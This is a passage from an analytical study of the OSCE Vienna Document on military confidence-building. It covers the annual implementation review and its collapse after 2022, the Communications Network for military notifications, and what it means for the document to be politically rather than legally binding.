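Each state sends its Vienna delegation, and the Forum strongly encourages governments to send experts from home as well. For the 2022 meeting it also invited the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly and the Partners for Co-operation, which are countries outside the region, such as Japan, that have formal ties with the organization. The Forum's chair speaks at the opening, but states take turns chairing the sessions in French alphabetical order, starting where the previous meeting stopped. Montenegro chaired the last session in 2021, so Norway was next in 2022, followed by Uzbekistan (*Ouzbékistan* in French).

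### One cycle

On 24 November 2021, at a 75-minute plenary held by video link, the Forum set the date of its 2022 meeting to review the confidence measures. No state objected. Earlier in the plenary, delegations had argued about Russian troops near Ukraine, the kind of dispute the measures are meant to settle. Russia's delegate said the accusations aroused "not so much irritation as mirth". He mocked Western governments for putting the number of troops first at more than 100,000 and then at 92,000, and said nobody had presented any facts to support the talk of an invasion.

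The decision laid down the following timetable.

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2022 | Conflict Prevention Centre | Circulates a survey of the military information states have exchanged, a survey of the suggestions made in 2021, a report on recent trends, and a report on the meeting of the heads of verification centres |
| By 1 February | Delegations | Name volunteers to moderate the working sessions and to write the reports on them |
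| By 11 February | Moderators | Circulate topics and questions for their sessions |
| 1–2 March | All states | Hold the meeting |
| Next Forum plenary | Chair of the closing session | Reports to the Forum |
| Within one month | Conflict Prevention Centre | Circulates a list of the suggestions for improvement |
| Within two months | Chair of the closing session | Provides a full summary, with the session reports |
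| By the end of 2022 | Forum | Decides on the date, agenda and procedure for 2023 |

Verification centres are the national military offices that send inspectors abroad and escort foreign inspectors at home. Their heads hold a separate meeting, and the annual review starts with their report.

The meeting has three working sessions over two days. The first covers the Global Exchange of Military Information and the opening chapters of the Vienna Document, which deal with annual data, defence planning and the reduction of military risks. The second covers the remaining chapters, including those on notification, observation, inspection and the Communications Network. States put forward suggestions in the third.

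The Forum tried to keep speeches out of these sessions. It required delegations to submit opening statements in writing and allowed no formal statements in the working sessions. In its decision, it described the sessions as "informal meetings of national experts" and asked delegations for concrete examples from their own experience. It also encouraged moderators to concentrate on suggestions that other delegations might support. That makes good use of two days, though it presumably favours small technical changes over proposals that a major power dislikes.

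The Forum recommends that a delegation interested in a suggestion from the meeting write it up as a "food-for-thought paper", an informal text for discussion. If the paper is well received, the delegation can turn it into a draft decision, which needs consensus like any other. If no delegation takes up the suggestion, it stays on the Conflict Prevention Centre's list, which goes out again before the following year's meeting.

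### What became of the proposals

The numbering of the meetings suggests that they were held every year from 1991, a few months after states adopted the first Vienna Document, to 2022. The 14th took place in March 2004 and the 32nd in March 2022, exactly one a year. The OSCE's *802nd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* set the dates of the 26th, which fits the same count. The review therefore continued through the wars in the former Yugoslavia and after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

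The format seems to have changed little. The OSCE's *Consolidated Summary of the 2004 Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* consists of a chair's report and reports on the working sessions, the same parts the Forum prescribed for 2022. In 2011 the states again spent two days on the Vienna Document and the Global Exchange. The OSCE's *Journal of the 2011 Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* lists statements by only four delegations (the Netherlands, France, Hungary and Moldova), which is consistent with most of the discussion being informal.

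According to the OSCE's annual report for 2004, that year's meeting allowed "a complete review of all implementation measures" and produced about 40 proposals. The review cannot have been very detailed. If the session for suggestions lasted four hours, the maximum on the 2022 timetable, each of the 40 proposals would have had six minutes. The Annual Security Review Conference, a broader meeting on security held that June, produced even more proposals, over 100.

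The Forum's total output gives a rough upper limit on how many of the 40 proposals from the 2004 meeting could have become decisions. In 2011, one of its busier years, the Forum adopted 21 decisions and other documents on all subjects. Some of its decisions are purely administrative, such as the two for the 2013 review, one on the dates and venue and the other on the agenda and procedure. If the Forum was about as productive after the 2004 meeting as in 2011, it could have turned about half of the proposals at most into separate decisions within a year, and the real share was almost certainly far smaller.

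None of the 40 suggestions made at the 2004 meeting changed the text of the Vienna Document for at least six years, because states did not amend it between 1999 and 2010. At the 2004 rate, the twelve annual meetings between the 1999 and 2011 editions would have produced nearly 500 suggestions, many of them surely repeats, yet the 2011 edition changed very little. The Forum has settled so little of substance since 2014 that the share of suggestions adopted since then must be close to zero.

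States can agree more easily on voluntary guidance, but updating it is still slow. At the plenary of November 2021, Latvia reported on the OSCE's best-practice guides for small arms and ammunition. The guides do not come from the annual review, but like many of its suggestions, they are technical and modest. Latvia's representative said that states do not have to follow the guides, so the texts "should be able to attract consensus". Even so, nine of the 17 guides had entered review, and the Forum had adopted updates to two.

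### The case for a review without verdicts

The meeting is probably more useful than its number of decisions suggests, because states can resolve some problems there without a formal decision. For example, an inspection team may arrive with a new navigation device that the escorting officers refuse to let it use. At the annual meeting, the two states' verification centres can agree on what inspectors will bring next time without settling who was right. Experts from the other 55 states hear what was agreed, and some may change their own practice. None of this requires a vote or a new text, and almost none of it appears in the public record.

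It also matters that officers can describe their own difficulties at the meeting without creating evidence against their government. If the meeting could find a state in violation, governments would send lawyers with prepared statements, and experts would take a risk by admitting that an inspection had gone badly. The ban on formal statements makes sense only because the meeting has no legal consequences.

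States in the region have also been reluctant to have judges settle their disputes. In 1992 they agreed on a convention creating an OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration. Glod reports that no state has ever used it or any of the related procedures for settling disputes. She thinks governments prefer to negotiate directly, worry about binding decisions from outside, and in some cases hardly know the procedures exist. States would probably not have used a tribunal for the Vienna Document either.

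There is a good argument for reviewing implementation through peer discussion instead of a tribunal, but it only shows that discussion works when both sides want the measures to work. An inspector can settle a misunderstanding about equipment with a colleague. If a government has decided to hide an invasion force, its experts have nothing useful to say in a working session and the other states know it, as was the case at the 2022 meeting.

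### The meeting of March 2022

By the time the 32nd meeting opened, the EU (2022) wanted to postpone it. The EU told the other delegations that assessing military transparency in the first week of the war was "simply a mockery". But the Forum had adopted the date in November, and changing it required everyone's agreement, which was "apparently not possible". The EU did not name the state or states that refused. The consensus rule usually makes it easy to block a meeting, but here it prevented a postponement because the date was already set.

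At the opening session, the EU condemned the invasion and announced that it would not take part in the working sessions. Nine other states, including Ukraine and Norway, aligned themselves with the statement, so 36 of the 57 participating states supported it. Norway was supposed to chair the working sessions.

In its statement, the EU accused Russia of "persistent non-implementation" of the Vienna Document in recent years. It also said that Belarus had never credibly explained why Russian forces were on its territory, and so had pretended to follow the letter of the consultation procedure while ignoring its spirit. These were serious allegations, but the meeting had no means of deciding whether they were true, even though it was the only annual event devoted to compliance. A ruling on Belarus's explanations would have made little difference by then, because the invasion had already begun.

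The 2022 annual meeting formally took place on 1 and 2 March, in Vienna and by video, although Glod writes that the meeting "was not held in 2022-2024". The OSCE's *Journal of the 1004th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists a report on it by Uzbekistan, which chaired the closing session. Nearly two thirds of the states declined to join the working sessions, so there cannot have been much of an assessment, and Glod may have discounted the meeting for that reason.

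### Who stopped the later meetings

The Forum was due to settle the arrangements for 2023 by the end of 2022. Glod's report is the main evidence that no meeting was held in 2023 or 2024. She does not give reasons or name an objector.

Russia is the obvious suspect, since it blocked many of the Forum's ordinary plenaries in those two years, and the UK Government condemned it for this at the end of three terms in a row. But in the autumn of 2022, when states should have been arranging the next review, Russia was presenting itself as a supporter of such meetings. In *On the cancellation of the 3rd Biennial Meeting* (2022), which concerns a different review, of the commitments on small arms and ammunition, the Russian delegation to the OSCE thanked Belgium, then in the chair, for being ready to hold the "traditional politico-military meetings" of the OSCE's yearly cycle, and said it was disappointed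 that there was no consensus on this one.

The statement makes it plausible that other states objected in 2022, but it does not rule out that Russia blocked the meeting, since a government can reject every acceptable format and then publicly regret the result. The other states did have a motive. In an analysis for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Graef (2025) describes a policy of "no business as usual" that EU and NATO members and like-minded states adopted after the annexation of Crimea and tightened after the full-scale invasion. The policy now limits direct communication with Russia and Belarus, excludes military inspections in both countries and keeps the war at the centre of every security discussion.

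A technical review is hard to fit into that policy. Its working sessions do not include formal statements, and the agenda covers the Vienna Document chapter by chapter as though the measures were operating normally. A Western expert would have had to discuss the details of inspections with Russian colleagues while the expert's own government refused to send inspectors to Russia. The policy cannot be the whole explanation, however, because its earlier version had not prevented the annual meetings after 2014.

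The two sides may also have blocked each other, if Ukraine's supporters would accept only a meeting that dealt with the war and Russia would accept only one that did not. Both could then truthfully say they had been willing to meet. This is a guess, but it would explain why neither seems to have claimed the veto.

The position for 2025 is unclear. Glod's account ends with 2024, and her report came out in March 2025, around the time a meeting would normally take place.

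On 22 October 2025 Finland, as chair, informed the Forum of a "lack of consensus on holding" the annual meeting in 2026. The official journal of the OSCE's *1118th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025) records this in one line under "any other business", without naming an objector or giving grounds. It also records a point of order by Russia, but under the earlier item on the war, so there is no reason to connect the two. The wording shows that the states had not agreed to hold the meeting at all, rather than just disagreeing over dates or the order of topics. The Vienna Document says they "will hold" one each year.

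### Why the yearly promise did not hold

The flaw in Chapter XI is that a state can prevent the annual review by withholding agreement on the arrangements, without renouncing the commitment or even arguing against it. Before one year's meeting ends, states will "normally" agree on the agenda and dates for the next. If they fail, the chapter states that this is not a sufficient reason to prolong the meeting and that they can agree later, but it provides no default date or agenda in case they never do.

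States could have avoided this fairly easily while relations were good by fixing the meeting for the first week of March every year unless everyone agreed to move it. The chairs already rotate automatically, and the agenda needs little negotiation because the first two working sessions follow the order of the Vienna Document.

Glod instead suggests that the Forum adopt a narrow "consensus-minus-one rule" for procedural decisions such as adopting agendas. Like the OSCE's existing exception, this rule could not overcome objections from two allied governments, let alone a large group of Western states. A standing date looks like the better design because it would hold unless all 57 states objected.

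The 2022 meeting had a guaranteed date and still failed as a review. States that do not want to discuss inspections with Russia can stay away. A standing date would still have had smaller benefits. Governments that had not sent their data would have had to explain themselves every March, the surveys and lists of suggestions would have had an audience, and experts who still wanted to talk would have had an occasion to do so. It would also have been clear which states boycotted each meeting, whereas outsiders cannot tell from the October 2025 journal who objected.

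States can still agree to hold large security meetings in Vienna. The Permanent Council's Annual Security Review Conference took place on 17 and 18 June 2026, according to the OSCE's *Second day of the 2026 Annual Security Review Conference* (2026). The conference's broad subject probably makes agreement easier. Delegations can use the meeting to put their political case to one another, as Serbia did on the second day when it restated its position on Kosovo. Attendance does not imply that any state is still carrying out the Vienna Document with Russia.

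The Forum still handles some of the review's smaller tasks at its weekly meetings. According to the journal of the OSCE (2026), at the plenary of 1 July 2026 the chair raised the reminders for the yearly exchange of information on landmines, and the director of the Conflict Prevention Centre circulated an informal paper on arms control on behalf of the OSCE's Secretary General. A plenary can handle these items in a few minutes, but it is a poor substitute for two days among inspectors because it is attended mostly by the Vienna delegations.

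## The Communications Network

A government connected to the encrypted Communications Network can send a message at any hour without the other states' agreement. By contrast, the states have to agree every year on whether to hold the annual review.

### Why embassies were not enough

Embassies are a poor way to circulate military notices. A foreign ministry announcing an exercise must send the same text to all 56 other participating States, and small states do not have embassies in all of those capitals. Embassies also close at night, and in a serious crisis they may close altogether. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations with Russia on the first day of the 2022 invasion.

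In a June 2026 article, the OSCE uses a 1983 NATO exercise to illustrate the danger of poor information. Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike, and they raised alert levels and mobilized units until luck and back-channel diplomacy eased the tension. The exercise was presumably Able Archer 83, and historians still disagree about how close it came to war. It is an awkward example because Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons with few troops in the field. A notification rule based on troop numbers might therefore not have covered it. A direct line would have helped mainly if Soviet leaders had used it to ask about the exercise.

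The states agreed to set up the network as part of the first Vienna Document, in November 1990. Days later, their leaders adopted the CSCE's *Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990). Before any terminals had been installed, a supplement to the Charter allowed the CSCE's council of foreign ministers to open the network to "other CSCE-related purposes".

According to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, the Netherlands established the system in 1992. The equipment seems to have been in place slightly earlier, since Tech Monitor's *CSCE Gets Network from Cap Gemini Sogeti and H-P* (1991) reported on 6 November 1991 that the two companies had finished installing it. The network cost $1.35 million and linked offices of the 38 countries that then belonged to the CSCE. Regular traffic may have begun only in 1992, which would explain the two dates.

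Ten years after the network started, OSCE staff were still making "significant efforts" to connect more states, according to the organization's annual report for 2002. *Permanent Council Decision No. 492* also approved extra money to modernize the system.

### The system today

The network now has about 150 end-user stations in almost all of the 57 capitals, or between two and three per state. According to the OSCE, they are in foreign and defence ministries, the agencies that handle military inspections, and bodies responsible for cyber security. Each station consists of a PC and a cryptographic device, which encrypts everything sent to and from Vienna over the internet. The servers are in a secure location there.

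The stations run three purpose-built applications. Governments use one for formal messages under the agreements and another to submit their yearly figures on military forces. The third lets them analyse the notifications and data that states have exchanged since the network began.

All traffic passes through a central server in Vienna, which needs only one line per state. Connecting every pair of *n* capitals directly would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 1,596 for 57 states. However, a fault at the centre could cut off every state at once.

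The states also have to trust the Conflict Prevention Centre, which operates the network. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading traffic on the internet, but the Centre's authorized staff evidently see much of the content, because they write reports from it. According to the OSCE, the Centre collects, archives and reports on 16 annual exchanges of information. The OSCE's *Confidence- and security-building* explains that the Centre sends states monthly, quarterly and annual reports on how they are carrying out the confidence measures.

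For years the staff did this work in Excel spreadsheets. The OSCE then sought a contractor to build a database called the Information Management and Reporting System (iMARS), covering the Vienna Document, the Global Exchange and the information states share on small arms, arms transfers, landmines and the Code of Conduct. The original plan gave access only to OSCE staff, but in the OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), the Centre presented iMARS as a way for governments to receive "real-time military data updates" over the network.

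"Real-time" here can only describe how quickly the Centre passes on states' submissions. A government's yearly troop figures are valid as of 1 January, so they are at least six months old in July, even if a database displays them instantly.

### The rules of 1999

The Communications Network Document, which the Forum adopted on 6 October 1999 in the OSCE's *Decision No. 5/99* (1999), governs the network. It replaced the communications chapter of the 1994 Vienna Document. The network's stated purpose is to provide direct links between capitals for messages about the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, among other things. The states commit to connecting to the network and agree that it will "complement the use of diplomatic channels".

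The document defines a "message" as any official communication between states over the network, and a "notification" as a communication in an agreed format. Because every message is an official communication of the sending state, a government cannot easily dismiss one later as the work of a junior officer. Each state names a point of contact, announces any change in advance, and monitors its station so that it can send and receive notifications around the clock.

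The formats exist in all six OSCE working languages (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), which removes most of the need for translation. If a Russian officer enters 10,000 in the field for troops, a Spanish officer can open the same form in Spanish and find the number in the same place. Senders may write free text in any of the six languages and should add a translation where recipients need one to understand the message quickly. Each state indicates at least two languages in which it would prefer to receive messages.

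States without a station depend on the Conflict Prevention Centre, which forwards messages when the sender adds it as an "information addressee". If the sender forgets to add it, an unconnected state may not hear about the exercise.

The 1999 document sets no priority levels for messages, so under its text an urgent question about troops near a border has the same standing as a routine yearly return. It also names no back-up line for when the servers fail, though governments could presumably use their embassies. The network's Standard Operating Procedures, a separate manual for users, may cover urgent messages and outages.

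The Communications Group, a working group of experts from the delegations under the Forum, is responsible for that manual. It reviews the procedures every year, oversees security, equipment and software, and settles technical questions. This is a sensible division of labour, since few delegations would want to spend plenary time on technical details. The group also drafts decisions about the network for the Forum, but these need consensus, so a single state can still block a major change. A representative of the OSCE Secretary General chairs the group, and under the 1999 document it meets three times a year.

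The document divides the costs as follows.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Buying, running and maintaining the central server | All states, in proportion to their OSCE contributions |
| A national end-user station and staff training | The state that uses it |
| Sending a message from the station to the server | The sending state |
| Passing the message on to its recipients | The sending state, apparently, through a yearly bill from the Conflict Prevention Centre |

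Under these rules, a government that told more countries about its exercise paid slightly more. The charge probably mattered more in 1999 than it does now that traffic travels over the internet. The shared part is a bigger weakness because it depends on the OSCE's finances, which exposed it to the long budget deadlock. The OSCE nevertheless reports that the data exchange continued and work on iMARS went ahead in 2024.

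National offices also need people who know how to fill in the forms. In 2024, the OSCE added online courses in English and Russian on the Vienna Document and military information exchange. Altogether, 915 people from 51 states have taken its courses on the Forum's work.

### One notification from start to finish

Suppose an imaginary participating State, Norland, plans an exercise called Autumn Shield with 10,000 troops, starting on 1 October 2027. Because this is above the Vienna Document's threshold of 9,000 troops, Norland must notify the other participating States at least 42 days ahead, by 20 August.

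An officer at Norland's defence ministry opens the application for formal messages and chooses the form for military exercises. The main entries might look like this.

| Field | Norland's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Autumn Shield |
| Purpose | Training a division in defensive operations |
| Dates | 1–14 October 2027 |
| Area | The eastern training area, with map co-ordinates |
| Troops | 10,000 |
| Major weapons | 120 tanks, 300 armoured combat vehicles, 80 artillery pieces |

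A real form is longer, but a neighbour would want these facts first. Under the Vienna Document, a state must give much the same details when it temporarily enlarges a unit or activates a reserve one. IFSH's *Vienna Document 1994* (1997), a reprint by a Hamburg peace research institute, lists the unit's name and place in the command structure, the purpose, the number of troops, the dates, the location and the number of each type of major weapon. If Norland called up a reserve brigade of more than 2,000 troops for more than 21 days to take part in Autumn Shield, it would also have to report that 42 days ahead, unless its annual data already covered it.

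The officer addresses the notification to the other 56 states and to the Conflict Prevention Centre, so that the Centre can forward the text to any capital without a station. The cryptographic device encrypts the message and sends it to the server in Vienna, which passes it on to the recipients' stations. The recipients have undertaken to monitor the network at all hours, so they should get a message sent at 11 p.m. that same night.

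Norland next wants to know whether everyone has received the message. The 1999 document does not require recipients to acknowledge messages. It describes an accounting module on the central server that calculates the cost of passing on each message, so the server must have kept some record of deliveries, at least while states paid this way. But a delivery record shows only that a message reached a station, not that an officer read it. To be certain that a particular neighbour has seen the message, Norland can telephone or ask for a written reply.

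A recipient that sees nothing odd in the notification can file it. A more careful recipient compares it with Norland's annual data and its calendar of planned activities. If the training area is close to the border, the neighbour may ask Norland why it chose that area. It can also request an inspection of the exercise, and if the activity looks unusual and threatening, it can start the formal consultation procedure. Norland does not have to invite foreign observers, because that duty begins at 13,000 troops.

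When a state enlarges or activates a unit without advance notice to the troops involved, the 1994 text lets it wait until the change takes effect before telling other states, so they may not get the usual six weeks to prepare, however fast the network is.

### One channel for several agreements

The network served two legally binding treaties as well as the politically binding Vienna Document, mainly because all three required officials in the same capitals to send one another forms about tanks, aircraft and inspections. With a separate system for each agreement, one verification office might have needed three terminals.

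The agreements could still have different rules. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), for example, has its own protocol on notifications and an annex on the format for exchanging information. Sending a message over the network does not change its legal force. Under the 1999 document, the body in charge of each agreement defines what it needs from the network, while the Forum manages the system and consults the treaty bodies on matters such as security.

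All OSCE states shared the cost of the central server, although only some of them belonged to the CFE Treaty. Those outside it apparently accepted this as the price of a common system.

Adding further agreements to the network was fairly simple. The 1999 document already provided for Open Skies, although that treaty entered into force only on 1 January 2002, according to the Nautilus Institute (2011). In January 2007 the Forum opened the network to the arms control agreement in the Dayton peace accords through the OSCE's *Decision No. 1/07* (2007), using a 1999 clause that lets other OSCE-related bodies propose their own uses. States now also use the network for cyber security notifications.

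The treaty traffic must have shrunk as the treaties lost members. The CFE Treaty was almost defunct by the end of 2023. The United States withdrew from Open Skies in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The remaining Open Skies members still have flights to notify, but far fewer of those between Russia and the West, which mattered most.

The OSCE's public reports do not break down the network's traffic by agreement, so the size of the fall is unknown. The network survived, probably because it did not belong to either treaty. A system built only for the CFE Treaty would have had little traffic after 2023.

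### Who is still connected

The OSCE calls the network "highly reliable", but neither its description of the system nor its 2024 annual report includes a count of messages or a record of outages, so outsiders cannot check whether failures have been rare. The OSCE also does not name the unconnected states, which may be very small countries with no armed forces to report.

It is also unclear whether Russia and Belarus still use the network. "Almost all" capitals could include both, and there is no public sign that either has disconnected. The routine staff briefing on the network during Belarus's term in the chair suggests that work continued as normal that spring, but it does not prove that Belarus was sending messages.

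Russia's refusal to send its annual data is a separate matter, because a government can withhold data and still keep its station on to read what others send. In January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, Russia's envoy to the Vienna talks on military security, told the other states that Russia would not provide its data for that year. Arms Control Today reported that he blamed Czechia, which had suspended its Vienna Document commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had said it would not take part in the exchange and would stop sending certain routine notifications.

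Gavrilov's other, more practical reason was that Russia assumed any data it shared would reach the two countries it had complained about, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). The concern was reasonable, although it was also convenient for a government at war. A sender can leave a country off the list of addressees but cannot stop another recipient from forwarding the file, and encryption does not help once an authorized user has opened it.

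Other governments have tried selective sharing. The OSCE reports that military information exchange remained "at a high rate" in 2024, although some states sent nothing and others left out certain recipients. The network can carry these selective exchanges without difficulty, but it then becomes less of a common source of information, since an officer in one capital may have data that a colleague in another has never received.

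### Delivery and verification

When the network works properly, Norland's message reaches the right offices in a form they can read. It counts as Norland's official statement, whether or not it is true, and governments can find it again years later.

The network transmits troop figures but does not verify them. If a state reports 10,000 troops and sends 16,000, the other states receive the false figure. The notification still has some value, because once inspectors or satellite images show a larger force, the other states can compare the evidence with the state's own official figure, and it has to explain the difference. Without the notification, it could have claimed that it never promised to stay at 10,000.

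A missing message is harder to deal with. Norland might tell nobody about Autumn Shield, or present it as two unrelated exercises of 5,000 troops each, below the threshold. The other governments would receive nothing and could not tell from the network whether Norland was hiding an exercise or had none to report. Under the 2012 amendment, a full year of silence from a country with an active army is suspicious in itself, but a month of silence is not.

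The network also does not guarantee an answer to a question. The 1999 document requires states to be able to receive messages but sets no deadline for replying. The 1994 Vienna Document goes slightly further on defence plans and budgets. Any state may ask another for clarification within two months of receiving its information, and the state asked should make "every effort" to answer fully and promptly, though its answer may still explain very little.

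Inspections are supposed to fill these gaps. A foreign team can drive to Norland's training area and compare what it finds with the form. But EU and NATO members no longer send inspectors to Russia or Belarus, so if either country does notify them of an exercise, they have to check the details with satellites and other intelligence. Large states have those means, but many smaller ones would have to rely on what an ally chose to show them.

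## What politically binding means and why states chose it

The Vienna Document is not a treaty, so Russia did not break one when it stopped sending the other states its annual military data. In the closing provisions of the 2011 edition, the OSCE states call its measures "politically binding" and bring them into effect on 1 December 2011. The 1999 edition ends with the same wording and an effective date of 1 January 2000.

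The states had chosen this legal status long before, in Helsinki. The CSCE's *The Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) closes with a request that Finland send the United Nations the text, which it describes as "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 requires UN members to register every treaty they conclude. An unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they cannot rely on it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. The 35 signatories did not register the Final Act because it was not a treaty.

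This wording was indirect. According to *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977), the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to stating explicitly in the text that the Final Act was not a treaty. Finland instead explained this in a letter to the UN Secretary-General, based on drafts that the major governments had negotiated. Western delegations also said during the conference that they were making no legal commitment, and Schachter found no evidence that any other signatory disagreed.

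The United States particularly wanted the Final Act not to be a treaty. One likely reason is that the Act calls Europe's frontiers "inviolable", and a treaty containing that word could have looked like legal recognition of the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, which Washington had always refused to give. The Soviet Union wanted the text to carry as much weight as possible.

The signatories committed themselves to the Final Act by declaring their "determination to act in accordance with" it. Its tenth principle covers both legal and political duties. States will "conform with their legal obligations under international law", and they will "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act. Lawyers such as Schachter call an agreement of this kind nonbinding and the OSCE calls it politically binding, but both terms describe the same legal status.

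### Treaties, commitments, options and declarations

OSCE states have adopted texts of four kinds.

| Kind of text | What a government has agreed to | OSCE example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | An obligation under international law | The 1992 convention creating the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration, which binds only the states that ratified it |
| Politically binding commitment | A specified act that the other states may expect of it | The annual exchange of troop figures under the Vienna Document |
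| Voluntary measure | An option it may take up or ignore | Information on paramilitary forces under the Vienna Document 1994 |
| Declaration | A shared aim, with no particular act attached | The 2010 Astana declaration's vision of a "security community" |

One document can contain both politically binding and voluntary measures. In the 1994 edition of the Vienna Document, reprinted by IFSH, states "will" report the size and equipment of their armed forces, but they give similar information on paramilitary forces "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". A government therefore breaks a commitment if it leaves its tanks out of the report, but not if it leaves out its border guards. The OSCE's later cyber measures are all voluntary.

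States can also turn a voluntary measure into a commitment without a treaty, by adopting a new text with firmer wording. Advance notice of large manoeuvres first appeared in the Final Act, where it "rests upon a voluntary basis". In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the same states made notification politically binding and added inspections.

A text's legal status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and obligations, and its title and level of detail are poor guides to that status. Vague language often suggests that they did not, but Schachter warns against relying on it, since the UN Charter contains very general undertakings and is certainly a treaty. Governments can also make precise commitments without binding themselves legally. In 1908 Japan agreed to restrict the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that Washington would not pass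 discriminatory laws against Japanese immigrants. The two governments probably did not consider this legally binding, yet they observed it until Congress passed such a law in 1924.

The Vienna Document's requirements are extremely detailed, although they are not legally binding. When a state introduces a new type of tank, the 1994 text requires it to report the calibre of the main gun, the unladen weight, whether the tank has night vision and the width of its tracks in centimetres. The state must also supply photographs from the side, the front and above.

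### What follows from the status

The Vienna Document takes effect without parliamentary ratification. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a separate text that sets out the general rules on treaties, a delegate accredited to a conference may adopt a treaty's text on behalf of a state. Consenting to be bound by the treaty is a further step that usually requires more authority, and often ratification at home. In the Forum, adoption is the last step, so an ambassador who raises no objection may commit the government from that day.

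This is convenient for governments, especially the American one, which needs a two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) found in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the "executive agreements" that presidents conclude without the Senate. Legislators lose influence as a result. The Case Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every international agreement within 60 days of its entry into force, but the department did not count texts with only "political or moral weight". Schachter saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not ask for those too, and in 2022 Congress asked for the more significant ones.

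No court can order a state to comply with the Vienna Document or to compensate the others for a breach. Schachter concludes that states aren't liable for breaching nonbinding agreements, because governments have made many of them and have never claimed damages under them. He points out that one could logically treat such an agreement like a contract that either side may end at will, with damages due for any breach before then. The lack of a court makes less difference in arms control than one might expect. Even under the legally binding CFE Treaty, the parties took their disputes to a Joint Consultative Group, which needed consensus to decide anything.

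Politically binding commitments still have some legal effects. One is estoppel, the principle that a party may not go back on a position that others have relied on. Schachter's example is a government that agrees informally on how to share out the seats of an international body and then challenges the election as invalid. Similarly, if a state admitted foreign officers to inspect an exercise under the Vienna Document and then prosecuted them for entering a closed military area, their government could argue that the state had agreed to such visits and could not now treat this one as a crime.

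The more important effects are political. Officials treat a commitment as an instruction from their government, so a defence ministry officer compiles the troop figures every December without asking whether a court could require it. A commitment also gives the other parties a right to complain. Schachter argues that once a state has agreed to a rule on a subject, it can no longer claim that the subject is entirely its own business. Belarus could not reasonably object when Lithuania asked about Belarus's exercise with Russia in February 2022, though it could still give a poor answer.

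### Stopping without leaving

The Vienna Document has no withdrawal clause. A treaty normally has one, and if it doesn't, treaty law supplies rules on whether and how a party may leave. Treaty law also covers what happens when a party stops complying.

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. Under Article 62, a state can end or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what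 it still has to do. It cannot do so if its own breach caused the change.

The treaty-law rules on suspension do not govern the Vienna Document. When Czechia suspended its commitments towards Russia, it did not have to prove a material breach or show that Russia's conduct had specially affected it. Russia then cited the Czech suspension as a reason for withholding its own data, and no rule prevented it from relying on a reaction to its own invasion. Czechia would have had a much stronger case than Russia under treaty law, but because the document is only politically binding, each government could give whatever reasons it liked and the others had to judge them for themselves.

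It is unclear when Russia stopped taking part in the data exchange. Glod dates the suspension to 2022, a few weeks before the invasion, whereas Arms Control Today reported an announcement in January 2023. Glod may have the wrong year, but no official date exists to settle the matter, because a state can stop carrying out the Vienna Document without giving notice. Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty, by contrast, has an exact date because the treaty required a notice period.

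Russia has not necessarily left the Vienna Document either. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes the text as applicable and politically binding for all 57 states. On that view, Russia is still a participant but is not complying. Schachter allows that parties can end a nonbinding agreement by ignoring it so extensively that they have plainly rejected it. But he was writing about whole agreements, and most states still exchange their data, so Germany's position looks right for the document as a whole. It is less certain whether a single state can drop out in this way, and neither the text nor any court will settle this.

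This uncertainty makes it easier to return. Russia could resume its part in the Vienna Document by submitting a file over the Communications Network, whereas a state that has withdrawn from a treaty usually has to rejoin, with a new ratification and perhaps the consent of the remaining parties. The disadvantage is that the other states cannot tell whether Russia has paused or left permanently, so they have to plan for both.

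Treaty law did not ensure orderly exits either. The CFE Treaty let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia suspended it anyway in December 2007 and remained a party for almost 16 years without carrying it out. Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, when, according to Glod, it left and Belarus began to represent it indirectly.

A legally binding Vienna Document would also probably not have made any difference in February 2022. The UN Charter, which is a treaty, already bans attacking another state, and Russia invaded Ukraine regardless.

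### Why governments prefer informal texts

Governments normally want others to believe their promises, yet they often choose a form that makes those promises less believable. Guzman, an American legal scholar, calls this "puzzling" because international law already has few means of enforcement.

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives the classic explanation. By signing a treaty, a state stakes its national reputation on keeping it. Governments choose less formal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge or a struggle over ratification, settle a matter quickly and quietly, or stay free to change or abandon the terms. Informal deals can cover very serious matters. Lipson's example is the Cuban missile crisis, which Washington and Moscow ended without a treaty.

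The Vienna Document is informal in its legal status but formal in almost every other respect. The states avoided ratification, and they can change the text through a decision of the Forum. But the document is quite unlike a private understanding between two leaders. The states negotiated it in public view for years, publish it in six languages and present new editions as achievements. Its pledges are also specific, so a government can't easily claim that it misunderstood them.

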